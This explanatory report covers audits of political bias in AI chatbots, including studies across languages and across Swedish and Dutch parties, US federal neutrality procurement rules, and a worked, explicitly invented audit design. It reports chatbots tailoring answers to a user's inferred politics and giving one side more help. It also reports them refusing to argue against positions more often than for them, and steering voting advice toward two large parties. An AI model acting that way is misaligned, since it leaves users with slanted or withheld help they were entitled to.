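Models also respond to users who state their politics. Fortune (2025) reports on an MIT study of 16 million election answers, in which remarks such as "I am a Democrat" swayed the models to varying degrees. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) points out that when a chatbot instead infers something about people, they may not know that it has done so and is using the inference.

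### Personalisation that treats both parties alike

Suppose ChatGPT moved its answers by exactly the same amount for Democrats and Republicans. Both groups would get equally helpful, thorough and friendly answers, so the model would meet the equal-treatment standard. (The Princeton average does not establish this. A shift of 0.10 could also come from 0.20 for one party's supporters and none for the other's, so an auditor should report the two separately.)

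The two groups would still learn different things. Suppose there are five good arguments for a higher minimum wage and five against, and an answer has room for four. Without memory, everyone gets two of each. With memory, supporters get three arguments for and one against, and opponents get the reverse. The average over all users is balanced, and every sentence may be true, but no user gets a balanced answer. Fisher and colleagues call this reflective neutrality.

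The equal-justification standard deals with answers tailored to the user's political side better than a swap test does. Such tailoring passes a swap test between the parties, but it fails the equal-justification standard because the answers differ only on account of the user's side. A model that doubts a post because a Republican wrote it fails for the same kind of reason. Tailoring also seems to conflict with the rule in OpenAI's Model Spec against guessing which perspective a user would like.

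Some personalisation is clearly justified. If a restaurant owner and a waiter both ask how a higher minimum wage would affect them, their jobs are relevant, because the owner needs to know about the wage bill and the waiter about take-home pay. But the answers should also tell the owner that better pay can reduce staff turnover and the waiter that the restaurant might cut hours.

The Princeton design can't fully separate the two kinds, because Democrats and Republicans also differ in where they live, what they do and what they worry about. Part of the shift towards a user's party might come from these relevant facts. A follow-up could pair invented accounts that differ only in party, such as two nurses in Ohio, one of whom has praised Republicans and the other Democrats. Invented accounts are less realistic than real ones, so the two methods would complement each other.

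### The same request in 16 languages

*Clash of Languages* tested 11 models from nine developers in 16 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Thai, on 14 topics such as immigration, crime and AI regulation. For each combination of model, language and topic, the researchers requested 10 passages for a position, 10 against it and 10 neutral ones, which produced about 74,000 in total.

The researchers scored these passages on a scale built from each model's own arguments, because they didn't want to use a Western left-right scale. Software converts every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For each combination, a simple classifier then learns to tell the passages in favour from the passages against. It places the neutral passages on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour), and their average position is the "neutral point".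 If a model's neutral passages on immigration sit halfway in English but much closer to the favourable side in Greek, the neutral point has moved.

Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point, topic for 26% and the model for 12%. On every topic, the languages were further apart than the models, typically 3.4 times as far. A user can therefore expect a bigger change when switching from English to Thai than when switching from Claude to Mistral.

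Language accounts for 62% of the systematic variation, but systematic variation is only 12% of the total. The other 88% is variation between the ten prompts in each group, which made the same kind of request in different words. So language explains about 7% of all the variation, and the choice of model about 1.4%. An auditor who sent one prompt in each language would mostly measure the effect of wording, so repeated sampling matters even more when comparing languages than when testing in English alone.

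No language was consistently more favourable or hostile than the others. The effect of language was largest for democracy and gender and smallest for renewable energy. Two languages could be far apart on one topic and close together or in reverse order on another, so a developer can't fix this with a general correction for one language, such as Arabic. The pattern was similar across models. The average results of ten models had a correlation of 0.61 with the eleventh's, which suggests a common cause, perhaps similar training text.

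Translation is another possible common cause, since Claude Opus 4.7 translated all the prompt phrases once and every model received the same versions. To see how much word choice could matter, the researchers compared prompts that used different synonyms, such as "about" and "regarding". Changing the synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163, while changing the language moved it by 0.284 and changing the model by 0.085. Translation could explain a good part of the language effect, though probably not all of it.

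A harder problem is that the language can change both the answer being measured and the opposing cases it is measured against. If a model makes a milder case for a higher minimum wage in Japanese than in English, an identical neutral passage will look closer to that case in Japanese. The researchers acknowledge that some variation between languages is legitimate, but they argue that comparing a model's answer with the cases it makes for each side removes this variation. This seems only partly right, because the two sides of a debate can also differ between countries. Unequal treatment would be clearest among people who vote in the same election, such as English and Spanish speakers in Texas, because they need the same information about the candidates.

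The researchers also graded 12,318 matched pairs by Anthropic's method and found 14.5% of them uneven. Every model did worst on gender, immigration and climate change. In the uneven pairs, the side in favour got more help 11.5 times as often as the side against. On those three topics, the side in favour supports gender policies, migration and environmental policies, which fits the left lean that other studies have found. On crime, though, it supports "security measures". On healthcare, the model had to argue against "medical services", which hardly anyone opposes, so a weaker answer there is weak evidence of bias. Three AI judges put the share of even-handed pairs at between 86% and 97%, but they agreed on the direction of the imbalance and the worst topics.

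### Eight parties instead of two

The minimum wage would make a poor test question in Sweden, where unions and employers set pay floors by agreement. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) therefore took most of its questions from three online voting guides for Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. The study tested six models in Swedish on 107 propositions, such as "Sweden should adopt the euro", and 77 writing tasks, from speeches to Instagram captions. Each model received every combination of proposition and task in a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable version, for a total of 148,302 requests.

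Another model labelled each answer from +2 (gives only arguments for the proposition) to −2 (gives only arguments against it), with 0 for a balanced answer. A model's position b on an issue is its average over the neutral versions of the tasks. The voting guides gave each party's position p as +2, +1, −1 or −2. The distance between a model and a party is then

D = average of |b − p|

over the 97 propositions on which all eight parties had a position. The table shows five of the parties, from left to right.

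| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Center Party | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.54 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.58 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT Chat | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.66 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

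All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party and Sweden's largest, though Grok was practically as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), quotes Bruinsma as saying that the models often end up near the middle of Swedish politics.

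That is a fair summary of the figures, but the method makes a middle position likely. A balanced answer scores 0, and no party can score 0. A model that wrote only balanced text would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to the party that most often chose "agree" or "disagree" over "completely agree" or "completely disagree". GPT gave mostly balanced answers on 77 of the 107 propositions, so its closeness to the Social Democrats may mean only that this party chose milder answers.

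The models also tended to support whatever proposition they were given. With neutral prompts, no model argued mainly against any of the 107 propositions. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender, a progressive demand, and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a conservative one. The prompts may partly explain this, since the paper's example of a neutral request is for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". A model that argues for every proposition it receives will look centrist on a list with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing propositions. To prevent this, an auditor could test each proposition together with its opposite.

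Grok didn't follow this pattern on gender, which makes the evidence about it stronger. It scored −0.46 on the third legal gender and +1.92 on the repeal, taking the more conservative side both times. Its answers also favoured banning burqas in public, imprisoning children and deporting foreigners for minor offences more than the other models' answers did. The widest gap was on requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, where Grok scored +1.22 and the others averaged −0.03. Grok wrote one-sided text in favour of a proposition more often than any other model, which probably inflates some of these scores but can't explain its negative score on the third legal gender.

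When the prompt asked for one side, all six models usually complied, arguing in favour 83% to 93% of the time and against at least 97% of the time. In *Clash of Languages*, by contrast, the models refused requests to argue against a position more often than requests to argue for one. The researchers in Sweden had not yet finished checking the labels against human judgements. They also tested the models without chat history, so they could not have found an effect like the one in Princeton's audit.

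### Where the middle is

With eight parties, the middle position isn't obvious. On the proposal for a third legal gender, the Left Party, the Greens and the Center Party scored +2, the Liberals −1, and the other four parties −2. The midpoint between the extremes is 0, the average is about −0.4, and the median is −1.5. Weighting the parties by votes would probably move the average further against the proposal, because the Social Democrats oppose it.

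Each way of defining the middle has drawbacks. The halfway point ignores how many parties hold each view, while a simple average gives a tiny party as much influence as the largest one. Weighting by votes makes the answer depend on which side is more popular. On this issue, the choice also changes which model looks unusual. Grok differed from the other five models, but its score of −0.46 was very close to the Swedish parties' average. The other models' +0.83 was on the supportive side of the middle, however it is defined.

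The middle is also a position that some parties hold and others reject. People who want Sweden to leave the EU do not regard a compromise on membership as neutral. The middle also moves over time. Bruinsma and colleagues note that the Social Democrats have moved to the right on crime and defence. A model that aimed for the centre would have had to move with them, even if the evidence about prison sentences had not changed. The middle differs between countries too, so the same text about public healthcare could be left of centre in Ohio and unremarkable in Stockholm. According to Bruinsma and colleagues, a similar test in the United States placed all the models closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

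An auditor can test for equal treatment without defining the political middle, by requesting a speech for each of the eight parties and comparing the quality of the speeches. With 28 possible pairs of parties, this takes more work than an American test, but it would reveal whether a model writes well for the two largest parties and poorly for the rest. For overviews, the auditor can group the parties issue by issue, as PARETO did with its participants.

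### Voting advice in the Netherlands

Before the election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested chatbots on questions with a known right answer. It built voter profiles from the statements in two established online voting guides, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, so that each profile matched the views of a particular party. It then asked four chatbots to name the three best parties for each profile, according to its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026). The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat, and each party had 200 profiles, according to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*.

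In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. For one chatbot, the figure was more than 80%. If all 15 parties then in parliament had equal numbers of profiles, a perfect adviser would have put one of these two first in about 13% of cases. The authority's press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), adds that the chatbots almost never put parties such as the Christian Democratic CDA first, even for profiles that matched those parties exactly. The authority calls this a "vacuum cleaner effect", in which one party on each side draws in the voters around it.

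Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share of the chatbots' voting advice at 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA's at 25%, a modest difference between right and left. An audit that compared only those two sides might have passed the chatbots, even though smaller and centrist parties lost out.

Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a system that predicts likely text may treat a large party on the user's side as a "safe choice". The two parties were also the ones that forecasters expected to win the most seats. If this is the explanation, the chatbots followed a kind of uniform rule that would have favoured any equally prominent party. Prominence is still a bad reason to recommend a party to a user who asked which one shared their views. It also can't fully explain the results, since the chatbots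 recommended JA21, a young party with much less media coverage, surprisingly often.

The authority wants providers to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, and it says the safeguards they announced often did not work. A year later, ChatGPT made two recommendations in 576 answers, which suggests its safeguards have improved, although the Princeton researchers asked different questions in a different country. A government answer in the records of the Tweede Kamer (2026), the Dutch lower house, discusses purpose-built AI voting aids in the 2026 municipal elections and cites a news report that one had recommended parties that weren't standing. The government believes these tools' answers remain unreliable even under very strict instructions.

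### Are newspapers held to the same standard?

Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025), in *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"*, object that Europeans routinely read partisan newspapers that tell them how to vote, and ask why a chatbot should have to be more neutral. They also doubt that anyone can measure neutrality impartially. Both work for The Future of Free Speech. They worry most about what governments might do with vague powers over political content, and point to Turkey, where a court partly blocked Grok in July 2025 over answers it considered insulting to President Erdoğan.

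This is a strong argument against a legal duty to be neutral, but it doesn't really apply to the Dutch findings, where the chatbots' main fault was inaccuracy rather than partisanship. People would also criticise a newspaper if its voting quiz matched Christian Democrats with the PVV. Newspapers are also easier to check, because everyone who buys one gets the same editorial and most readers know roughly what its political leaning is. A chatbot's personalised answer appears in one person's account, and the Princeton researchers needed 160 volunteers to see how such answers varied.

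Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt propose a wide choice of models with different outlooks, including open-source ones, instead of neutrality rules. That would help if the available models differed in outlook and users knew how. Grok differs from its competitors on several Swedish issues, but Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took very similar positions on them. All 11 models in *Clash of Languages* were least even-handed on the same three topics. A user who switched from one of these models to another to avoid bias would therefore often find much the same bias.

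## The US government's "ideological neutrality" requirement

A July 2025 executive order requires the language models that the US federal government buys to be politically neutral. Agencies have since written this requirement into contracts in quite different words. Some versions forbid developers to build in bias on purpose, while others forbid bias whatever its cause.

### From executive order to memorandum

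President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It allows agencies to buy only models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". One of these, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

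Under "ideological neutrality", models must be neutral between political parties and must not "manipulate responses" to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

Trump left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets procurement policy for federal agencies. Its director, Russell Vought, issued them on 11 December 2025 in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. He repeated both principles but left out the words "such as DEI".

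Agencies must ask a vendor for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a system card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Most large developers already publish the first three. An agency that wants more assurance can also request the system prompt, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and the results of any bias evaluations the vendor has run. Vought gives the example of testing prompt pairs on political topics, as Anthropic does.

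The memorandum sets no passing score. If an agency learned that a model had passed 66% of its pairs, as Llama 4 Maverick did in Anthropic's test, it would have no rule for deciding whether that was good enough. A vendor that has never tested for bias has no results to hand over, which gives vendors a reason not to test.

Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls the guidance relatively limited, since it bans no particular model and mainly requires disclosure. The guidance also exempts national security systems. But the penalties are serious. Vought told agencies to make the requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that agencies can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation. Under the executive order, the vendor then pays the cost of removing the model. A contractor that knowingly bills the government while violating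 a material term may also face a claim for triple damages under the False Claims Act. The memorandum expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise.

### Three versions of one clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which many other agencies buy goods and services, so its standard clauses apply to a large part of the market. Its first draft of an AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March and required contractors to "make commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality. It named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of dogma even though Vought had dropped the phrase. It also left out the exemption for judgments that the user requests or can see, so read literally, it might have covered a model designed to write one-sided arguments on request.

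GSA published a second draft in June. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the draft no longer mentioned diversity, equity and inclusion, but it listed ways a contractor might "introduce or embed" partisan judgments, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the duty had become stricter, because contractors now had to "ensure" neutrality, without the qualification about commercial efforts.

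The version GSA issued around 1 October is much weaker. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that this version drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design and configure the model to answer factual questions with accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. This is roughly the truth-seeking principle without the neutrality principle.

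| Document | Wording on neutrality | Strength of the duty | Names DEI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of dogmas, and no judgments "intentionally" encoded unless requested or visible | Agencies may buy only models developed this way | Yes |
| OMB memorandum, December 2025 | The same | Agencies must put it in contracts | No |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | The same, without the exemption | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Yes |
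| GSA draft, June 2026 | No judgments "intentionally" introduced or embedded, with a list of methods | The contractor must ensure it | No |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | No ban on partisan judgments, only a duty of accuracy and objectivity | "Reasonable efforts" | No |

Part of the neutrality principle remains. The government can still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase in the clause since March, and it can suspend the model at any time. According to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), contractors must still supply documents tied to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists them. If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor is liable for removal costs of up to 25% of the order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

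GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its regulations, so contracting officers could use it immediately. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the effective date is 19 October and formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording could change again.

### Can a contractor guarantee neutrality?

The June draft drew more than 75 comments. In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, objected that most contractors use or integrate somebody else's model and "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", because only the developer controls the training. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the software company Palantir made a similar complaint and asked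 GSA to withdraw the rule. Several companies also considered terms such as "unbiased AI principles" too vague.

The objection to a guarantee is convincing, because even the developer can't promise that a model will never give a slanted answer, and a reseller has less control. But a reseller can still test a hosted model by sending it matched pairs, which requires no access to its training data or internal workings. The Coalition accepts that contractors can document their prompts and sample the outputs. Contractors can also change the system prompt. A reasonable contract could therefore require a reseller to test the model as delivered, report the results and correct what it can.

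Vagueness is harder to fix because the government's tests are secret. The March draft did not require the government to disclose its benchmarks. The June draft required disclosure only when the government cited biased AI as the reason for an adverse action, according to Pullin and colleagues. Goldfarb and colleagues also keep their test prompts secret, but they publish their standards. A contractor that knows neither the test questions nor the standard can't tell in advance whether its model complies.

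Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah" and told Will that the changes reflected how "unworkable" the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks it is right to test models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. If an official asks a model to summarise research on the minimum wage and the summary ends with an unrequested paragraph on poverty, that paragraph could be relevant evidence, an attempt to persuade, or both. Without a definition, whether it counts as unsolicited ideological content depends on who reads it.

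Other departments have written their own versions. On 20 October the Pentagon issued guidance with three templates for choosing transparency requirements, soliciting bids and writing contracts. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but that each part of the department may adapt the language to the risk and context of a purchase. That flexibility makes sense for a department that buys both chatbots and logistics software, but it also means that two offices could hold the same model to different standards.

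### Intent or output

The executive order forbids developers from "intentionally" encoding partisan judgments. Most of the audits described so far measure outputs, which can differ without anyone intending it. Four hypothetical cases show how a test of intent and a test of outputs can give different results.

| What the developer did | Do the answers favour one side? | Did it intentionally encode a judgment? |
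|---|---|---|
| Secretly instructed the model to favour a higher minimum wage | Yes | Yes |
| Trained on text that happened to favour a higher minimum wage, and never checked | Yes | No |
| Found that lean in its own tests and sold the model anyway | Yes | Unclear |
| Secretly instructed the model to favour a higher minimum wage, but the model ignored the instruction | No | It tried, but no judgment reached the outputs |

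An output test would fail the model in the first three cases. The ban on intentional encoding clearly covers only the first. The second case may be common, since models often pick up leanings that nobody planned.

In the third and most difficult case, the developer didn't create the lean on purpose but chose to leave it in place. If that counts as intentional, testing for bias exposes a developer to liability it could have avoided by not testing. If it doesn't count, a developer can knowingly sell a biased model to the government. A contract could avoid this problem by requiring developers to test for bias and correct it, whatever its cause.

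The order could also be read to cover accidental bias. The sentence about "ideological dogmas" applies to the model rather than the developer, and it doesn't contain the word "intentionally", so an agency could argue that a model with an accidental lean is not a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool. But "manipulate" usually implies a purpose, and it's hard to see why Trump would have limited the next sentence to intentional acts if accidental ones already violated the rule.

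The Department of Energy chose to define neutrality by a model's outputs. Its contract clause, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), requires that a model "not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. Contractors must test for systematic bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and must fix, at no extra cost, any material bias that the government identifies. If they don't, the department can withhold payment. The clause doesn't cover the contracts under which companies and universities manage the department's laboratories, but the department has promised further guidance on those contracts.

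This clause is easier to audit than a ban on intent, and it doesn't reward developers who never look for bias. But taken literally, it is a strong version of the equal-treatment standard. "Any viewpoint" includes the view that a well-tested vaccine is dangerous, and a model that reports the evidence disfavours that view. The Department of Energy also requires factual and accurate outputs, so a sensible official would accept answers that follow the evidence. The clause would be clearer if it allowed differences based on evidence and required contractors to apply the same threshold to both sides.

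Evidence of intent is still useful. If an audit finds that a model writes worse essays for one side, the system prompt and the instructions to raters may show why. Vought's memorandum lets agencies request information about system prompts and training, so an agency could use prompt pairs to find a difference and this information to check the developer's explanation. The information alone is weaker evidence, because a developer can write neutral instructions and still produce a slanted model.

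### Judgments that the user requests or can see

The exemption for requested judgments is easy to defend because a model that argues one side on request is following its user's instructions. For example, a speechwriter at the Department of Labor may need the best case for a higher minimum wage, and an analyst may need the best case against it.

The exemption for visible judgments makes the rule partly a disclosure requirement. Trump told OMB to let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by being open about ideological judgments, for example by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. On this reading, a company could sell the government a model with openly conservative or progressive instructions. Gab's openly conservative model, Arya, might qualify. A progressive equivalent might also qualify, unless an agency considered its values a "dogma such as DEI".

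Disclosure also works better for some users than for others. A procurement officer can read a system prompt before signing a contract, but someone who asks a government chatbot about unemployment benefits probably won't read it, and may not know which company's model is answering. Vought partly recognises this by suggesting that models for the public may need more documentation. Requiring any judgment to be visible in the answer itself would be simpler.

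### Is a rule against "DEI" neutral?

The order gives three examples to support the administration's case. One AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, in images users requested. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Supporters can argue that these were real failures, that laws often mention the problem that prompted them, and that the words "such as" allow the order to cover right-wing dogmas too.

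The first two examples are good evidence that models needed correction. Changing the race of the Founding Fathers is inaccurate, and helping users celebrate one race but not another violates equal treatment. But neither conclusion requires the word "DEI". The truth-seeking principle already covers the historical images, and a rule that requests differing only in race must get equal help would cover the refusal. (Both examples concern images, whereas the order applies to models that produce text. Vought tells agencies to use the guidance for image tools where practicable.)

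The main difficulty is how the order defines DEI. The definition includes distorting facts about race or sex, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. If an analyst at the housing department asks a model why black Americans are less likely to own homes, a truthful answer would mention the decades of discrimination by lenders and federal agencies that historians have documented. It might call this systemic racism, because many of the sources do. That answer could satisfy the order's truth-seeking principle but violate its ideological neutrality principle.

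A swap test makes the problem clearer. Suppose a later president ordered agencies to avoid models that favour "dogmas such as Christian nationalism", and defined the term to include concepts like religious liberty and traditional marriage. The order would still contain a general ban on partisan judgments, so officials could truthfully say that it also covered dogmas of the left. But conservatives would reasonably expect officials to look harder for conservative bias than for progressive bias, and vendors would train their models accordingly.

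Trump's remarks at the signing support the same concern. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. Political speeches are often blunter than the policies they announce, so this doesn't prove that agencies will enforce the rule against only one side. But officials and vendors will have heard that the president was objecting to left-wing bias.

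The general principle is therefore close to neutral, but the example and its definition are not. Vought's decision to drop the example was an improvement. GSA eventually dropped it too, but the executive order still contains it. Critics also worry about how officials will use their remaining discretion. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that even the October wording on objectivity leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to pressure a vendor, though much less than the earlier drafts did. An agency could address this concern by publishing how many complaints it received about bias towards each side and how it handled them.

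### What government may demand as a buyer

The First Amendment applies differently when the government regulates speech than when it buys a product. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could moderate posts. The Texas law was worded as a neutrality rule, barring platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But a majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts for its main feed, and that a state can't interfere with private speech to promote "its own vision of ideological balance".

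A law that required every chatbot to be politically neutral would face the same objection, even if it applied equally to both parties. The objection might not succeed. In *Moody*, the majority left open how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that decisions made by AI might have weaker protection because no person chose the message. A developer who writes a detailed specification of how its model should discuss politics has a better claim to be expressing something than one who leaves this to the training data. Under this reasoning, deliberate bias might have more constitutional protection than accidental bias, although the executive order treats deliberate bias as worse.

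As a buyer, the government has much more freedom. It can choose what its own website says about the minimum wage, so it can presumably choose how its own chatbot discusses the subject. *Rosenberger* doesn't prevent this. The university in that case was paying for students' own speech, and the Court distinguished such funding from cases where the government pays others to deliver its message. Trump relies on a similar distinction, saying that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace but has an obligation not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

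The government's freedom as a buyer has limits, though. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but it couldn't use the money to control what the groups said outside the programme. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a rubbish collector had criticised county officials, and the Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for their opinions. An agency could therefore reject a slanted model, but it would have a weak legal case if it rejected a neutral one because the company's chief executive had criticised the president.

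Whether the government is buying a language model or regulating it depends partly on engineering. A vendor can write a separate system prompt for government users without affecting anyone else. Choosing different training data for one customer is far more expensive, and the June draft listed training data among the things a contractor must keep free of partisan judgments. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement warned that one requirement in that draft, read literally, would mean maintaining a separate version of each commercial model for the government. If vendors changed the shared model instead, the government's terms would affect the answers their other customers received. The more a contract concerns the product as delivered to the agency, the easier it is to defend as an ordinary purchase.

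### The Missouri inquiry

In July 2025, the same month as the executive order, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after someone asked several chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism and some put Trump last. Bailey cited Trump's support for Israel as evidence that those rankings were wrong. He suggested that the companies might have deceived consumers by presenting their products as objective, and demanded internal records about how they shaped such answers. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to give a ranking.

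Bailey was acting as a regulator rather than a buyer, and treated a particular answer as proof of bias. Such an answer is much weaker evidence than a set of matched pairs. A ranking depends on which factors one counts, such as policy towards Israel, the response to attacks on American Jews, or a president's own remarks and associates. People can disagree about how to weigh these, so there is no single correct order for the five names. A model can also give a different order when asked again.

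To test this properly, an auditor would ask the question many times in different wordings, then ask for rankings on subjects where Republicans might expect a Democrat to come last, such as border security. If the models readily ranked presidents when Trump was likely to do badly but answered that the question was too subjective when Joe Biden was, the difference would be hard to justify. If they ranked everyone on every subject, the complaint would be about the ranking itself rather than a double standard. Bailey's inquiry also fails a swap test unless he would have sent the same letters over an answer that put Biden last.

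A narrower version of the complaint would be fair to both sides. If a company advertised its chatbot as impartial while secretly instructing it to disparage one party, consumers would have a legitimate grievance whichever party it was. To prove this, a state would need the instructions or a consistent pattern of answers. But if a state required a company to move a president up the list, it would be imposing its own idea of balance on private speech, much as Texas tried to do in *Moody*.

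## A full audit worked through, and how the cases compare

The eight cases measure different things, so a model could do well in one and badly in another. The table compares them, using the main example from any case that had several.

| Case | What it compares | Standard | Who judges | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court rulings | How a rule treats opposing speakers | Close to equal justification | Judges | How large an unequal effect is |
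| Twitter suspension study | Suspension rates and the sharing of low-quality links | Equal justification | Fact-checkers and a politically mixed panel | Whether Twitter chose its rules fairly |
| Anthropic's paired prompts | Answers to opposing requests | Equal treatment | A Claude model | Whether a difference is justified |
| OpenAI's bias score | Each answer and a written ideal of objectivity | Equal justification, with OpenAI choosing the reasons | A GPT-5 model | A double standard between two answers |
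| PARETO survey by Stray and colleagues | Approval from people on each side | Maximum equal approval | The public | A falsehood that both sides believe |
| Washington Post test | Whether answers argue for the left, the right or both | Equal treatment, measured roughly | A reporter, then AI models in the re-run | Which side a two-sided answer favours |
| Princeton field audit | Answers with and without a user's chat history | Equal treatment of users | Two AI judges from different companies | Whether relevant facts about the user explain a change |
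| Federal procurement rule | A model or its developer's conduct, and the contract's terms | Varies between contracts | Government agencies | Accidental bias, where the contract covers only intent |

Some of these methods can make up for each other's weaknesses. An auditor can run matched pairs as Anthropic does, ask the developer to explain the differences, and then examine the rule behind the explanations as the Supreme Court did.

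The audit below and all its numbers are invented. The audit uses 400 matched pairs, ten on each of 40 topics in US politics, to test a chatbot that writes essays, speeches and summaries on request.

### Choosing a standard and writing the pairs

The auditor starts by writing down the standard and what would count as failing it. This audit tests all the pairs for equal treatment, then tests those that fail for equal justification. To keep the arithmetic simple, it scores only whether each answer gives "full help", meaning that the answer does the whole task at the requested length without undercutting it. A real audit should also score depth and tone.

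The definition has to be strict enough to catch real differences but not so strict that no model can pass. Anthropic notes that if both answers had to put a word like "although" in the same place, models would rarely pass. The auditor should also decide at this stage how large a gap would matter, because someone who has already seen a 4-point gap can easily find a reason to tolerate 5.

Writing the pairs is hard because the two requests must be equally difficult as well as opposed. *Clash of Languages* leaves out two topics from an earlier version of the study, trust and political orientation, because the phrases for them named an attitude rather than a position on an issue, so arguing for and against them did not produce two opposing sides. Other pairs fail because they set a mainstream position against a fringe one, as the Post's question about conquest does, or because one request is worded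 more angrily than the other.

A panel with members from both parties can look for these faults before anyone runs the model. Members read the requests one at a time, in random order, and rate how extreme, hostile and difficult each one is. If members of both parties find one request much more extreme than its partner, the auditor rewrites the pair. The auditor should also vary which side argues in favour, since the Swedish study found that models tend to support whatever proposition they receive. If the left-leaning request argues in favour on the minimum wage, the right-leaning one should do so on another topic, such as school vouchers.

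### Sampling the answers

The auditor sends each of the 800 requests five times, each time in a new conversation with memory off, and records the model version, system prompt and date in case the developer disputes the result. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), the Post's article on its test, reports that Google and OpenAI both said they could not reproduce the Post's findings. The Post based its published percentages on one hand-labelled answer per question, but Schaul adds that it also asked every question five times and had an OpenAI model label the repeats. The shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable, so chance probably had little effect on the averages.

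In the invented audit, a request counts as getting full help if at least three of its five answers provide it, so each request produces one result. Counting the five runs as separate pairs would inflate the sample from 400 pairs to 2,000 and greatly overstate the certainty of any difference, because five answers to a badly written request are all affected by its faults.

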